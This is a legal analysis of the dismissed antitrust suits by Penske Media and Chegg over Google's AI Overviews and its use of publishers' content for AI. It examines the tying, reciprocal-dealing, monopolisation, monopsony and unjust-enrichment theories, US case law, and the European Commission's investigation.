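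### Search traffic and the use of content for AI

Singh reports that Penske and Chegg both alleged a tie in which Google made search referral traffic conditional on permission to use their content for AI. They alleged the same exchange in their reciprocal dealing claims. She writes that Mehta rejected the alleged tie because Google neither promised publishers any particular amount of traffic nor made any such amount conditional on their content. A publisher might get many visits, a few or none, depending on other factors.

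The "no formal bargain" reasoning is not entirely convincing as a point about conditions. A nightclub that turns away anyone in trainers has set a condition for entry, even if it doesn't promise to admit everyone in smart shoes. Likewise, Google's rule on crawling is a condition even though allowing Googlebot guarantees a site nothing, including any particular amount of traffic.

The ruling makes more sense as a finding that Google does not sell search traffic to publishers. A tie needs a first product that the seller supplies to a buyer. In *Northern Pacific*, that product was land, which the railway sold or leased, and the occupant knew exactly what it had received. In *Helena*, however, Mehta had already found no agreement under which publishers paid for search referrals "either with money or in-kind content". If Google does not sell referrals, it cannot make their sale conditional on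 the buyer taking something else.

The failure of this tie therefore depends, like the "no bargain" reasoning, on the finding that Google had not committed to provide traffic in return for content. But the claim would have failed even with a bargain. If Google had signed a contract promising *Variety* a million visits a month in return for AI use of its articles, *Variety* would have had the exchange that Penske alleged, but Google would still have been the one acquiring the content. Under *Helena*, that would have made the arrangement reciprocal dealing, not a tie.

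### Google Search and AI Overviews

Penske's other tying claim failed because the company had not plausibly alleged that Search and AI Overviews were separate products. According to Singh, Mehta saw Search and its AI features as one integrated product. The imaginary contract with *Variety*, committing Google to send visitors, would not affect whether users regard the two as one product, because they would still get AI Overviews as part of the results page.

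Mehta's *Helena* opinion sets out his reasoning on this point in detail, though the reports do not. A results page may contain ordinary links, advertisements, specialised listings and an AI Overview, and he found it hard to imagine people wanting one of these separately from Google Search as a whole. If AI Overviews were a separate product, he wrote, "then so is potentially every other type of search result Google delivers".

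Singh had argued the opposite in 2025. She pointed out that search engines existed for decades without AI answers, that people use ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude as standalone products, and that Google also offers Gemini separately. She added that in the government's case, Mehta himself had treated general search as a distinct market that generative AI had not replaced.

This shows separate demand for chatbots, which is not quite the same as separate demand for AI Overviews. Someone who opens ChatGPT may want to draft a letter or debug a program, and can ask follow-up questions. An AI Overview is a short summary that appears in response to a search, and few people would look for one elsewhere. Perplexity is the best example for Singh's side, since it sells answers drawn from the web and little else. But the clue from *Microsoft* favours Google, because Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo have also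 put AI answers on their results pages, and none has the power to force an unpopular feature on users.

Users' views weakly support the same conclusion. Singh and Scott Morton cite a survey in which about 82% of respondents were sceptical of AI Overviews, yet most wanted to keep them. People may well prefer a search page with a summary they don't fully trust to one with no summary.

Mehta's conclusion is therefore defensible, but his worry about every other type of result is not a strong reason for it. The demand test can distinguish features that have their own market from those that don't. For example, a flight-booking tool inside a search engine competes with independent travel sites, while a spelling correction does not compete with anything. Where AI Overviews fall between these is partly a question of fact, so Penske could argue that a judge should look at evidence of what users want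 before deciding, especially when a new feature is still changing quickly.

Even if there were two products, Penske would have had to show that Google forced users to take the second. Singh called this "trickier", because Google could say that anyone who dislikes an AI Overview can scroll past it. She replied that a default at the top of the page changes behaviour even when users aren't expressly forced, as the fall in clicks suggests. EU law would help a plaintiff more on this point, because it only requires that customers can't get the first product without the second.

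Penske also had to explain how the tie harmed it. A tie ordinarily takes business from firms that sell the tied product, which for AI Overviews are most obviously other AI answer services. Penske publishes magazines, so to count itself among the competitors Google was excluding, it needed the very broad market for online publishing, with AI Overviews treated as one of the publications.

### Indexing and AI use as separate rights

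Singh proposes a different pair of products, publishers' content for search indexing and the same content for training and grounding Google's AI models. On this view, Google accepts the first only if it also gets the second.

The evidence that search indexing and AI rights are distinct is better than the evidence for Search and AI Overviews. In their longer article, Singh and Scott Morton list AI licensing agreements between publishers and companies including OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Mistral, which show that buyers want AI rights without search indexing. Google indexed pages for years before it used them for generative AI, and its internal documents show that it considered letting sites refuse AI training while staying fully indexed. The opt-out of June 2026 also supports the distinction, although it weakens the claim that Google still forces the two together.

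Publishers also see search indexing and other uses of their content as separate. *Wholesaling of Search Indexes* (2025), by the US publishers' trade body News Media Alliance, accuses search engines of exploiting a "special privilege" to copy sites for indexing by reselling the material for other uses. It makes the same complaint about Brave and Microsoft's Bing as about Google. If small search engines also use indexed content for AI without permission, Google's monopoly can't be the only reason publishers lose control of it.

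Singh and Scott Morton's evidence of coercion is more mixed. They cite a Reuters Institute study in which 79% of leading US news organisations blocked OpenAI's crawlers but only 36% used Google-Extended to refuse Google's AI. They attribute the gap to fear of losing search visibility. The study gave that as one possible explanation, along with others such as ChatGPT's greater prominence and the earlier release of OpenAI's crawler. Singh and Scott Morton also report that honouring publishers' opt-outs would have removed about 80 billion of 160 billion tokens (the word fragments on which a model trains) from a Google training set. They conclude that half of publishers had opted out, but a few very large sites could account for much of that text.

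How well does this framing answer Mehta's point that Google was the buyer? Imagine a cannery that is the only buyer of peaches in a valley and refuses to take any grower's peaches unless it also gets the grower's plums. The growers sell both fruits and the cannery acquires both. Singh's framing has the same structure, so the two products no longer move in opposite directions, as they did in *Helena*. Google's role as buyer becomes part of the theory instead of a defect in it. (Singh and Scott Morton's article swaps the labels "tying" and "tied" at one point, but the argument works only if indexing is the tying product.)

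| Framing | Tying product | Tied product | Who sells | Who buys | Reason for failure, or open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Helena*, original complaint | Search traffic | News content for republishing and AI training | Google supplies traffic; publishers supply content | Publishers supposedly buy traffic; Google acquires content | Publishers buy no second product, so this is an exchange and not a tie |
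| *Helena*, publishers' brief | Google's search services | AI Overviews | Google | Publishers, on their theory | One product; a brief cannot amend a complaint |
| *Helena*, Mehta's version | Search traffic | Gemini chatbot | Google | Publishers, on their theory | Gemini may be separate, but publishers do not buy it |
| Penske and Chegg | Search referral traffic | Use of content for AI | Google supplies traffic; publishers supply content | Publishers supposedly buy traffic; Google acquires content | Google did not promise or condition any amount of traffic |
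| Penske, added claim | Google Search | AI Overviews | Google | Users, at no charge | Not plausibly separate products |
| Singh's proposal | Right to index content | Right to use content for AI | Publishers | Google | Does tying law cover a buyer's demand, and does Google buy either right? |

The remaining difficulty is that the *Northern Pacific* definition describes a seller who makes a buyer take something extra, whereas the cannery is a buyer that makes sellers supply something extra. Singh and Scott Morton adapt the forcing test from *Jefferson Parish* to a buyer who coerces sellers, but the hospital in that case was accused of forcing a service on patients, so the case supports them only by analogy. The analogy is good because the growers lose their free choice of buyer for plums much as the hospital's patients lost their choice of anaesthetist. A judge who insists on tying "in the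 way courts have understood it" could still decline to extend the law to coercion by buyers.

A judge could also revive the "no bargain" reasoning by asking whether Google buys anything from publishers. Unlike growers selling peaches, publishers get no payment for indexing and, according to Mehta, no promise of traffic. He wrote in *Helena* that Google generally does not pay to crawl, "in dollars or in kind with search traffic". Singh's framing does not need a promise of traffic, because the condition concerns which uses of a page Google will accept. But a court would still have to treat free permission to copy as something that Google acquires in a market.

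Copyright law makes it harder to settle whether there was a tied product. ICLE's *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a white paper from a law-and-economics research centre, points out that courts and policymakers have yet to determine whether training and grounding infringe copyright or fall within existing exceptions. If Google may use an article for AI without permission, it doesn't need to acquire a right to do so, and the supposed tied product may not exist. Other companies have bought licences, which suggests that the permission has commercial value, but a company may also pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get more convenient access.

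Finally, the framing does not by itself answer Mehta's footnote about rivals. OpenAI can still license an article that Google has copied, whereas the cannery's competitors can't use plums it has already taken. Singh and Scott Morton reply that when a powerful buyer harms its suppliers, that harm is enough, whether or not other buyers get less supply. Their argument depends on Google's power as a buyer, and they make it under Section 2.

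## The claims against Google acting alone

A firm can violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act without an agreement. In *United States v. American Airlines* (5th Cir. 1984), the president of American Airlines telephoned his counterpart at Braniff and proposed that both airlines raise their fares by 20%. Braniff's president refused, so there was no agreement and Section 1 did not apply. But the Fifth Circuit held that the proposal could be attempted monopolisation, because the two airlines together carried about three-quarters of the passengers at their shared hub, Dallas–Fort Worth.

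Five of Penske's seven claims fell under Section 2, and Mehta dismissed them all. Tobitt wrote that publishers cannot prove a Sherman Act claim because they never struck a "formal bargain" with Google. That is too broad as a statement of the law, and it omits Mehta's separate reason for rejecting the tie between Search and AI Overviews, that they were one product. Coverage of the ruling explains why the tying and reciprocal dealing claims failed, but gives no specific ground for dismissing the claims of monopoly maintenance, attempted monopolisation or monopoly leveraging.

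### Reciprocal dealing under Section 2

For its Section 2 reciprocal dealing claim, Penske had to show that Google had monopoly power and had used it to harm competition. The first was easy to show because Mehta himself had found in 2024 that Google had a search monopoly. For the second, Penske relied on the same coerced exchange of content for traffic that it alleged in its Section 1 claim. It said AI rivals had to win through innovation, while Google "starts miles ahead" because its search monopoly gets it content for free.

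Like the Section 1 version, this claim appears to have failed for lack of an agreement, because the theory requires an exchange. Similarly, a monopolist accused of shutting out rivals with exclusive contracts can defend itself by showing that it has no such contracts, even though Section 2 also covers other ways of shutting out rivals.

Penske could have described the same facts as a policy that Google imposed on publishers to protect its monopoly, rather than as an exchange. Penske's monopoly maintenance claim came close to this.

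### Monopoly maintenance

This claim required both monopoly power and conduct that excluded rivals. Penske Media said Google had "unilaterally" used publishers' pages for AI, while some of Google's competitors "must pay a significantly higher price for the same content".

Suppose a new AI search company pays publishers $50 million a year for content that Google gets for free. The newcomer has to recover that money through higher prices or spend less on something else, such as computing power. If enough competitors face the same problem, Google could keep its monopoly even if their ideas are better. This argument does not depend on Google having promised publishers anything.

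The argument is stronger for AI developers such as OpenAI, which has paid for content, than for rival search engines. Google replied that it had not stopped any other search engine from getting the same content for free, and Bing and Brave do use pages from their own crawls to produce AI answers. Penske said Google had misread its complaint and that no other search engine had enough power to make publishers accept such terms. But a search engine does not need that power if publishers leave their sites open to it anyway.

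Harm to AI developers can count as monopoly maintenance even if they don't run conventional search engines. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held Microsoft liable for suppressing Netscape's browser, which might have made Windows less important even though it was not an operating system. Chatbots could threaten Google in a similar way. Penske Media quoted Mehta's statement in his remedies opinion that generative AI products had "emerged as a competitive threat" to traditional search engines.

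Penske's argument is weakest where it links the content Google gets for free to its rivals' costs. Google did not raise the price OpenAI pays. If Google started paying for content, the newcomer in the example would still owe its $50 million. Penske therefore spoke of "relative" costs, but every firm that finds a cheaper way to operate raises its rivals' relative costs.

Google cited *Philadelphia Taxi Association v. Uber* (3d Cir. 2018) on this point. Taxi owners complained that Uber had undercut them by ignoring city licensing rules that they had spent large sums to follow. The Third Circuit found no antitrust violation because Uber had increased competition, to passengers' benefit. So a cost advantage does not violate antitrust law merely because a firm got it unfairly. Penske answered that unpaid publishers would produce less, but that does not obviously explain how Google keeps its monopoly,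 because every search engine would then have less to index.

Licensing deals worth tens of millions of dollars are a small expense for the largest AI developers, which spend billions on computing. Such deals are a more serious obstacle for start-ups, but Penske would have had to show that they kept start-ups from competing.

Even with a valid theory of harm to Google's rivals, Penske would still have had to show that a publisher could sue over that harm. Mehta had held in *Helena* that suppliers of content generally could not sue over reduced competition in search. To get around this, Penske relied on *Blue Shield v. McCready* (1982). Carol McCready's health plan paid for treatment by psychiatrists but refused to reimburse her for seeing a psychologist unless a physician billed for it. She alleged a conspiracy to exclude psychologists from the market, and the Supreme Court let her sue even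 though she was a patient, because her loss was "inextricably intertwined" with the psychologists' loss.

Penske said that Google likewise harmed its rivals by underpaying publishers. The comparison is incomplete because refusing to reimburse McCready gave patients a reason to avoid psychologists, while Google's failure to pay Penske gives Penske no reason to avoid OpenAI and, if anything, makes OpenAI's money more attractive.

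Reports of the ruling do not say whether Mehta dismissed this claim because of standing, a lack of harm to competition or something else.

### Attempted monopolisation and leveraging

These two claims concerned the market for online publishing, where Google allegedly threatened publishers themselves. Free content mattered because Google could use an article to answer a reader's question and so take the visit, and its advertising revenue, from the site that had paid for the reporting. Penske's brief was less direct about how this would harm rival search engines and AI developers, which also depend on published material and would have less of it if publishers cut back.

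The Supreme Court set out the elements of attempted monopolisation in *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993): anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise a market, and a dangerous probability of succeeding. For the conduct, Penske cited the reciprocal dealing it had already described, so this claim was open to at least some of the same objections.

To show intent, Penske Media cited Google's knowledge that publishers faced a "forced choice", its decision not to give them an opt-out and its wish not to draw attention to that decision. These facts suggest that Google knew it was harming publishers and went ahead anyway, but they are weaker evidence that it set out to take over publishing. A company can do great damage to magazines by trying to keep people on its search page longer, without wanting to become the dominant magazine publisher.

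To show a probability of success, Penske had to overcome the vague market definition and weak evidence of market share described earlier. It also had to explain what would stop new publishers from entering the market if Google came to dominate it. Penske argued that newcomers would be unable to reach readers whose questions Google had already answered, and would need expensive AI systems of their own to compete. Citing *Microsoft*, it argued that such barriers need not exist yet if the would-be monopolist would probably create them later. But in that case the D.C. Circuit reversed the finding that Microsoft had attempted to monopolise browsers, because the government had neither properly defined a browser market nor shown what would protect a monopoly in it.

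Penske took the elements of its monopoly leveraging claim from *Virgin Atlantic v. British Airways* (2d Cir. 2001): monopoly power in one market, use of that power to gain a competitive advantage in a second market, and resulting injury. Under this test, Penske would not have had to prove that Google was close to monopolising online publishing.

Google argued that the Supreme Court had ruled out leveraging as a separate claim, and it had strong support. *Spectrum Sports* held that Section 2 covers a single firm only when it monopolises or dangerously threatens to do so. In a footnote to *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court applied that rule to leveraging and added that the theory "presupposes anticompetitive conduct". Penske answered that some courts, including one in Mehta's district, still recognised the separate claim. It also said that Google had cited no case rejecting the theory against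 a company already found to have kept its first monopoly unlawfully. That finding helps to prove Google's power in search, but it doesn't show that Google threatened to monopolise publishing.

Reports do not give Mehta's ground for dismissing either claim. According to the standfirst of Campbell (2026), *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, neither suit made a compelling case that Google was leveraging its monopoly. The standfirst seems to use "leveraging" in its everyday sense, to describe the two lawsuits as a whole.

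### Refusal to deal

Google's refusal-to-deal defence could apply to several of these claims. Even a monopolist can usually choose its business partners, with a narrow exception that comes mainly from Aspen Skiing, a Supreme Court case about a joint ski-lift ticket.

In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller competitor, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket that let visitors ski all four mountains, and shared the revenue according to use. The larger company then demanded that Highlands accept a low fixed share, and ended the arrangement when Highlands refused. It wouldn't sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years.

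The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands. The larger company had abandoned a popular and presumably profitable product and turned down ticket sales at full price. It offered no convincing business reason for this. The jury could conclude that the company was willing to lose money in the short term to weaken its only local competitor.

The Court limited this exception in *Trinko*. Verizon had a monopoly over local telephone lines in New York, and federal telecommunications law required it to let rivals use its network. One rival's customer alleged that Verizon had filled rivals' orders poorly to drive their customers away. The Court found no antitrust violation and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2. Verizon had never voluntarily shared its network, so its reluctance to share it revealed little about its motives. The Court also worried that forced sharing would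 discourage investment and require judges to set prices and terms.

In *New York v. Meta* (2023), the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit that a group of states had brought against Facebook. Facebook had let outside developers connect their apps to its network, but barred them from using this access to copy its main features or promote competing social networks. The court described *Aspen* as a possible exception for a firm that had "voluntarily engaged in a course of dealing with its rivals" before shutting them out. It also rejected the argument that Facebook's rules amounted to exclusive dealing, since developers were free to build apps for other networks.

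Mehta had already applied this doctrine in Google's favour. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, he held in 2024 that Google had no duty to deal with a rival, so it could decline Microsoft's requests about how a Google tool for managing search ads should work with Microsoft's ads.

Penske Media replied that it was challenging a condition, not a refusal to deal, and cited Judge Leonie Brinkema's ruling in the Virginia case over Google's advertising technology. She wrote that courts should not assess a condition as a simple refusal to deal with rivals, even if it can be described as a "conditional refusal to deal". Without this distinction, a firm could defend almost any tie by saying it was only refusing to sell the first product separately.

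Penske was right that the doctrine does not excuse every condition. But courts usually condemn conditions that take business from the monopolist's rivals. In *Chase Manufacturing v. Johns Manville* (10th Cir. 2023), which Penske also cited, a dominant insulation maker allegedly threatened to stop supplying distributors that bought from a new competitor. Google did not stop publishers from licensing their articles to anyone else. In this respect, the publishers resemble the app developers in *New York v. Meta*.

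*Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) poses a further difficulty. Independent internet providers bought access to AT&T's lines while competing with it for customers, and they complained that AT&T charged so much for access that they could not match its retail prices. The Supreme Court held that a firm with no antitrust duty to deal with its rivals has no duty to offer them favourable terms either. Penske told Mehta that it was a supplier of content, not a rival in search. But it also described itself as a buyer of Google's search traffic and a competitor of AI Overviews in online publishing, which made its position look quite like that of the internet providers.

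### A course of dealing without an agreement

As a fallback, Penske argued that *Aspen* applied because Google had changed a long-standing course of dealing. Google denied ending one. Mehta's finding that the companies had no agreement does not automatically defeat this argument. In *Aspen*, no contract required the larger ski company to renew the joint ticket when it ended it, and Highlands still won. The earlier cooperation mattered as evidence that the arrangement made business sense, so ending it called for an explanation.

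Companies can have a course of dealing without promising to continue it. Mehta refused to infer an agreement from Google and Penske's history, but that refusal does not rule out a course of dealing between them.

His explanation for the traffic weakens Penske's argument more. If Google sends visitors to publishers because that is "how a general search engine works", it may never have chosen to deal with Penske the way the two ski companies chose to deal with each other. The ski companies negotiated how to share revenue and together sold a product that neither could offer alone, whereas Google and Penske never negotiated anything comparable.

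*Aspen* would have been a poor fit even if Mehta had found an agreement. Google still lists Penske's pages and sends them some visitors, so it has made the relationship worse for Penske without ending it. There is also no clear sign that Google gave up profits to hurt a competitor. It gained free material for its AI answers, and Americans searched slightly more after AI Overviews appeared.

The lack of an agreement also hurts Penske because it makes Google's conduct look more like one firm's independent decision, the kind of conduct US law protects most. It is unclear from reports of the ruling whether Mehta relied on the refusal-to-deal doctrine.

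### AI Overviews as a product improvement

Google's other general defence was that AI Overviews improved Search. Courts in Washington assess such an argument under *Microsoft*, which first requires the plaintiff to show that the monopolist's conduct harmed competition. The monopolist can then offer a justification, such as a better product. If it does, the plaintiff must disprove the justification or show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

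The D.C. Circuit wrote that courts are "properly very skeptical" of claims that a dominant firm harmed competition by changing its product, but it found two of Microsoft's design choices unlawful. Microsoft had left Internet Explorer out of the Windows tool for removing programs and had mixed the browser's code with the operating system's. Both choices discouraged computer makers from installing a rival browser, and Microsoft gave no adequate reason for either. Windows also sometimes opened Internet Explorer when the user had chosen a different browser. The court did not hold the company liable for this, because the government failed to rebut Microsoft's technical reasons.

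Google could probably meet the initial requirement to justify AI Overviews, since many people want quick answers and it can say that summaries help people find them. Its argument that it needed to obtain the content this way is weaker, given its later payments and opt-out.

Another part of *Microsoft* supports separating a product from the conduct around it. Microsoft developed its own software for running Java programs, which was faster than the original but incompatible with it. The court held that Microsoft could lawfully offer this product but could not deceive developers into writing programs that would run only on Windows. Penske similarly distinguishes AI Overviews from the way Google got content for them.

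Penske also quoted *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit wrote that changes in product design "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny". Mehta used almost the same words at the August hearing, according to Kint. The sentence helps Penske less in context, because Tyco won. Tyco had redesigned its blood-oxygen sensors, and hospitals complained that cheaper generic sensors didn't work with its new monitors. The court held that a genuine improvement is lawful unless the monopolist also does something else that harms competition.

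Penske therefore still had to identify something beyond the product improvement itself, and its main candidate was reciprocal dealing. Penske also said that the value of the improvement was a question of fact, which a judge should not decide on a motion to dismiss. That is a good reason not to dismiss a suit just because Google calls AI Overviews an improvement, but it doesn't help a complaint that fails to allege harm to competition. Reports do not show that Mehta adopted the product-improvement defence in his ruling.

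### The "essential facility" remark

At the hearing, Mehta made a passing remark about an essential facility. The doctrine behind that remark goes back to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railways controlled the bridges and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. The Supreme Court ordered the group to let other railways use them on fair terms.

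Lower courts later developed this into a test. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the Seventh Circuit required a plaintiff to show that a monopolist controlled the facility, that a competitor could not practically reproduce it, that the monopolist denied the competitor access, and that sharing was feasible. The D.C. Circuit had applied a similar doctrine in *Hecht v. Pro-Football* (1977), where the Washington Redskins' lease kept other professional football teams out of the city's stadium.

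The doctrine has been in doubt since *Trinko*, where the Supreme Court said it had "never recognized such a doctrine" and saw no need to accept or reject it. The Court added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can order a company to share. That point would help Google less than it helped Verizon, because no US regulator has clear power to set the terms on which publishers appear in search results. *Hecht* also remains precedent in Mehta's circuit, although judges there must now read it alongside *Trinko*.

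Penske did not plead an essential facilities claim, and one would have been difficult to make. Google had not denied Penske access to the index. The comparison with the St. Louis railways is strongest on the terms of access, since Penske could argue that fair terms would not include giving up its articles for AI. But a court would then have to decide which terms were fair for millions of websites, the kind of supervision the Supreme Court warned against in *Trinko*.

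### Unjust enrichment

Penske Media's last claim was under state law. Under the California cases it cited, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the plaintiff's expense. Penske said that Google had used Penske's articles to make money from AI Overviews and to increase Google's share price.

According to The Fashion Law, Google argued that the unjust enrichment claim lacked the required fraud, coercion or mistaken transfer. Google relied on *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (N.D. Cal. 2024), in which authors sued over the use of their books to train ChatGPT. The judge dismissed their unjust enrichment claim because they had not alleged that OpenAI obtained the benefit through fraud, mistake, coercion or request. Penske answered that it had alleged coercion through Google's search monopoly. They also disagreed about whether California allows unjust enrichment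 as a separate claim. Penske asked the court to treat its claim, if necessary, as one in quasi-contract, which allows a court to order repayment without a contract between the parties.

The lack of an agreement could help Penske here. California courts generally do not allow a quasi-contract claim where a valid contract covers the subject, so Google would find it harder to raise that defence after persuading a federal judge that no bargain existed.

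Mehta did not decide the merits of the state-law claims, so Penske could probably bring this one again in a California court. Federal law pauses the state filing deadline during the federal case and for at least 30 days after dismissal. But federal copyright law overrides state claims that are really complaints about copying, so Penske would have to persuade the court that its case was about the pressure Google applied and not simply Google's use of the articles.

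## Theories and laws that need no agreement

Two weeks after Mehta dismissed the Penske and Chegg suits, Singh proposed that the US government sue Google under Section 2 over its power as a buyer of publishers' content. That case would not depend on a bargain. Authorities in Europe have challenged similar conduct under laws that also require no agreement.

### What a sole buyer can do

Penske also called Google a monopsonist, or dominant buyer, but its leading claims relied on an exchange, whereas Singh's rely on the buying power itself.

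Suppose five reporters can each write one investigation a month. The work costs one of them $1,000, another $2,000, and so on up to $5,000, and each investigation is worth $6,000 to a website. If many websites compete, they bid the price up to about $6,000 and all five reporters write. If one website is the only buyer and pays everyone the same rate, it does best by offering $3,000. Three reporters accept, and the website makes $9,000. Offering $4,000 would attract a fourth reporter, but the website would gain $2,000 on the extra investigation and lose $1,000 on each of the other three.

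The reporters who accept get half of what competing buyers would have paid them. Readers lose too, because two investigations worth more than they cost never get written.

Singh and Scott Morton call Google's monopoly in search and its monopsony over publishers' content "two sides of the same coin". No other search engine would send publishers comparable traffic. Like Penske, Singh and Scott Morton treat the traffic Google sends as the price it pays for content, and they argue that this price has fallen.

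Publishing differs from the example because an article that already exists costs its publisher almost nothing to share, so Google can get it without paying. Any loss of output comes later, when publishers with less income commission less work, and this delay makes the harm harder to prove.

Section 2 applies to buyers. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of bidding up the price of logs to starve it of timber. The Supreme Court applied the test it uses when a seller cuts prices to drive out rivals, and the larger firm won. The government would therefore have to prove that Google has monopsony power and that it gained or kept this power by exclusionary conduct. For the exclusionary conduct, Singh points to Google's requirement that publishers who want to be indexed also supply their content for AI.

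### The finding that publishers accepted a price of zero

Mehta's reported finding that publishers "voluntarily acceded" to a zero price does not by itself defeat this theory. The three reporters also acceded to their price, as sellers who face a dominant buyer usually do. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), California farmers had signed contracts to sell sugar beets to refiners that had secretly fixed the price among themselves. The Supreme Court let the farmers sue. That was a Section 1 case, because the refiners had agreed with one another, but the farmers' consent to the low price did not protect the refiners.

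Singh and Scott Morton also say that Google's original free crawling of pages to build its index was not anticompetitive. If Mehta was describing that period, his finding is consistent with their account.

The plaintiffs' theory replaces agreement with coercion, so they need to show that Google made publishers supply content that they would have withheld or sold on other terms. A judge who thought publishers had willingly given their content away for AI as well would have to reject this theory. Mehta's earlier statement that publishers had no tenable way to refuse supports the plaintiffs, at least for the years before Google introduced its opt-out.

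The zero price also makes harm hard to measure. In the example, competing buyers would have paid $6,000, but nobody knows what competing search engines would pay to index a news site. They might pay nothing, since small search engines also crawl for free. For AI use, the licences that other developers have bought suggest a price above zero. But many of the best-known deals went to large publishers, and AI developers have also taken much material without paying, so a local newspaper might earn very little even in a competitive market.

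Google could also argue that the lack of an agreement still matters, because the Supreme Court's definition of tying, on which Singh and Scott Morton rely, begins with "an agreement by a party to sell one product". The government could answer that under Section 2 a policy Google applies to every site is Google's conduct, whether or not any site agreed to it. That answer seems right, but a cautious judge might want a precedent in which a buyer imposed a tie this way, and Singh and Scott Morton do not cite one that closely matches.

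### Showing harm to competition

US law generally lets a monopsonist pay low prices, just as it lets a monopolist charge high ones. Singh and Scott Morton acknowledge that Section 2 covers exclusion, not exploitation alone. So proof that Google underpays publishers would not by itself establish a Section 2 violation.

Their main authority on harm is *Telecor v. Southwestern Bell* (10th Cir. 2002). Southwestern Bell ran most of the pay phones in its part of Oklahoma and signed long contracts with the shops and other businesses that had space for them. The Tenth Circuit held that harm to the owners of these locations was enough, rejecting Southwestern Bell's argument that the plaintiff had to show harm to people who made calls.

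This helps them, but less than they suggest. Telecor was a rival pay-phone company that the contracts had shut out, so the case involved an excluded competitor as well as injured suppliers. Under the decision, a plaintiff doesn't have to show harm to consumers, but may still have to show that someone was excluded.

Google would answer that searchers benefit from AI Overviews. Singh and Scott Morton say that benefits in one market cannot make up for harm in another, a principle the Supreme Court stated in a 1963 bank merger case. But in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Court weighed effects on shops and cardholders together, because every card payment involves both. Google could describe Search as a similar platform that connects readers with publishers. Singh and Scott Morton reply that someone who reads a summary and clicks on nothing has made no transaction with a publisher. This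 is a good reply, and it is strongest for the searches that harm publishers most.

Falling output is one of several possible kinds of evidence of exclusion. Singh and Scott Morton cite a survey by Digital Content Next, the trade association that Kint runs, in which the median publisher's traffic from Google Search over eight weeks in 2025 was 10% lower than a year earlier. The drop was 7% for news sites and 14% for other sites. These figures measure visits, but the theory predicts a loss of journalism. A stronger study would compare spending on articles at sites whose subjects often trigger AI Overviews with spending at sites whose subjects rarely do. It would also have to account for the other causes of shrinking newsrooms.

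Another theory could rest on harm to rival AI developers. Jing (2026) argues in *Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field* that OpenAI has to negotiate for content like a normal buyer, while Google does not. These rivals compete with Google in the market where the injury occurs, which avoids the standing problem publishers had in *Helena*. But as with Penske's monopoly maintenance claim, Jing would need to show that Google's cost advantage keeps rivals from competing, not just that it is unfair to them.

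ICLE would leave publishers out of the competition case and let copyright law settle whether and on what terms Google may use their work. It thinks antitrust authorities should look at distribution instead. By putting its own answers above the ordinary results of a dominant search engine, Google may draw users away from other AI assistants that have no comparable way to reach those users. This is the most conventional of the three theories, and it needs no bargain with publishers. But it would do little for Penske, because Google could fix the problem by giving rival assistants more room on the page and still use publishers' articles for free.

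Showing harm to competition would be the hard part, whichever theory the government chose. Singh and Scott Morton cite a study of antitrust cases from 1999 to 2009 in which courts weighed a restraint's effects instead of condemning it outright. Courts dismissed 97% of those cases because the plaintiff had not shown such harm.

### Why Singh wants the government to sue

Singh thinks the antitrust agencies are better equipped than private companies to bring a new kind of monopolization claim on this scale. She made a similar argument a year earlier in an interview, The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of our Conference Call on "The Antitrust Case Against AI Overviews"* (2025). She said that Penske and Chegg had the resources to sue, but that federal agencies, or at least state attorneys general, should get involved because the case affected the future of the internet. She also wanted them to act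 early, because the courts had struggled to restore competition in search after Google spent years entrenching itself.

There are also legal reasons. The federal government does not have to prove the kind of private injury that publishers could not show in *Helena*. It can also demand a company's documents before filing a complaint, which would help it plead facts about coercion that publishers can only infer. The Federal Trade Commission has its own statute against "unfair methods of competition", which covers some conduct by a single firm that the Sherman Act does not, although courts have often been wary of applying it broadly.

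Jing agrees that the government should act but thinks that wealthy AI companies should sue if it doesn't. Singh had already told The Capitol Forum that she thought such suits unlikely, because companies that hope to become the next monopolies don't much want to set precedents against monopolists. They would also be awkward plaintiffs. OpenAI, for example, has argued in copyright suits that it may train on published articles without permission, and it would now have to complain that Google gets the same articles without paying.

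In October 2024, the US Justice Department suggested requiring Google to let websites opt out of any of its AI products while staying in Search, because publishers had "little to no bargaining power", according to Fortune (2024). Judge Mehta refused a later version of that request, but a new case based on Google's treatment of publishers could overcome his objections. It would be slow, since the search case took about five years to reach a remedies decision. As of October 2026, Singh was still urging the agencies to bring such a case.

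As a remedy, she and Scott Morton propose going beyond an opt-out and requiring Google to get a publisher's permission for each use of its content. They also consider letting publishers bargain as a group, or having a court or regulator set the price. Group bargaining addresses a problem that individual choice does not solve: a publisher that refuses Google's terms alone loses readers to competitors that accept them.

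### The European Commission's investigation

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm to abuse its position. A separate article covers agreements, so the European Commission does not need to prove one under Article 102. Article 102 also prohibits exploitation, so the monopsony theory does not face the largest obstacle it meets in the United States.

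In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Digiday's *Generative AI, not ad tech, is the new antitrust battleground for Google* reports that independent publishers had already complained to the Commission about AI Overviews. In its announcement, the Commission raised concerns that Google might be imposing unfair terms on publishers and on people who post videos to YouTube, and that it might be giving itself access to content that rival AI developers can't get.

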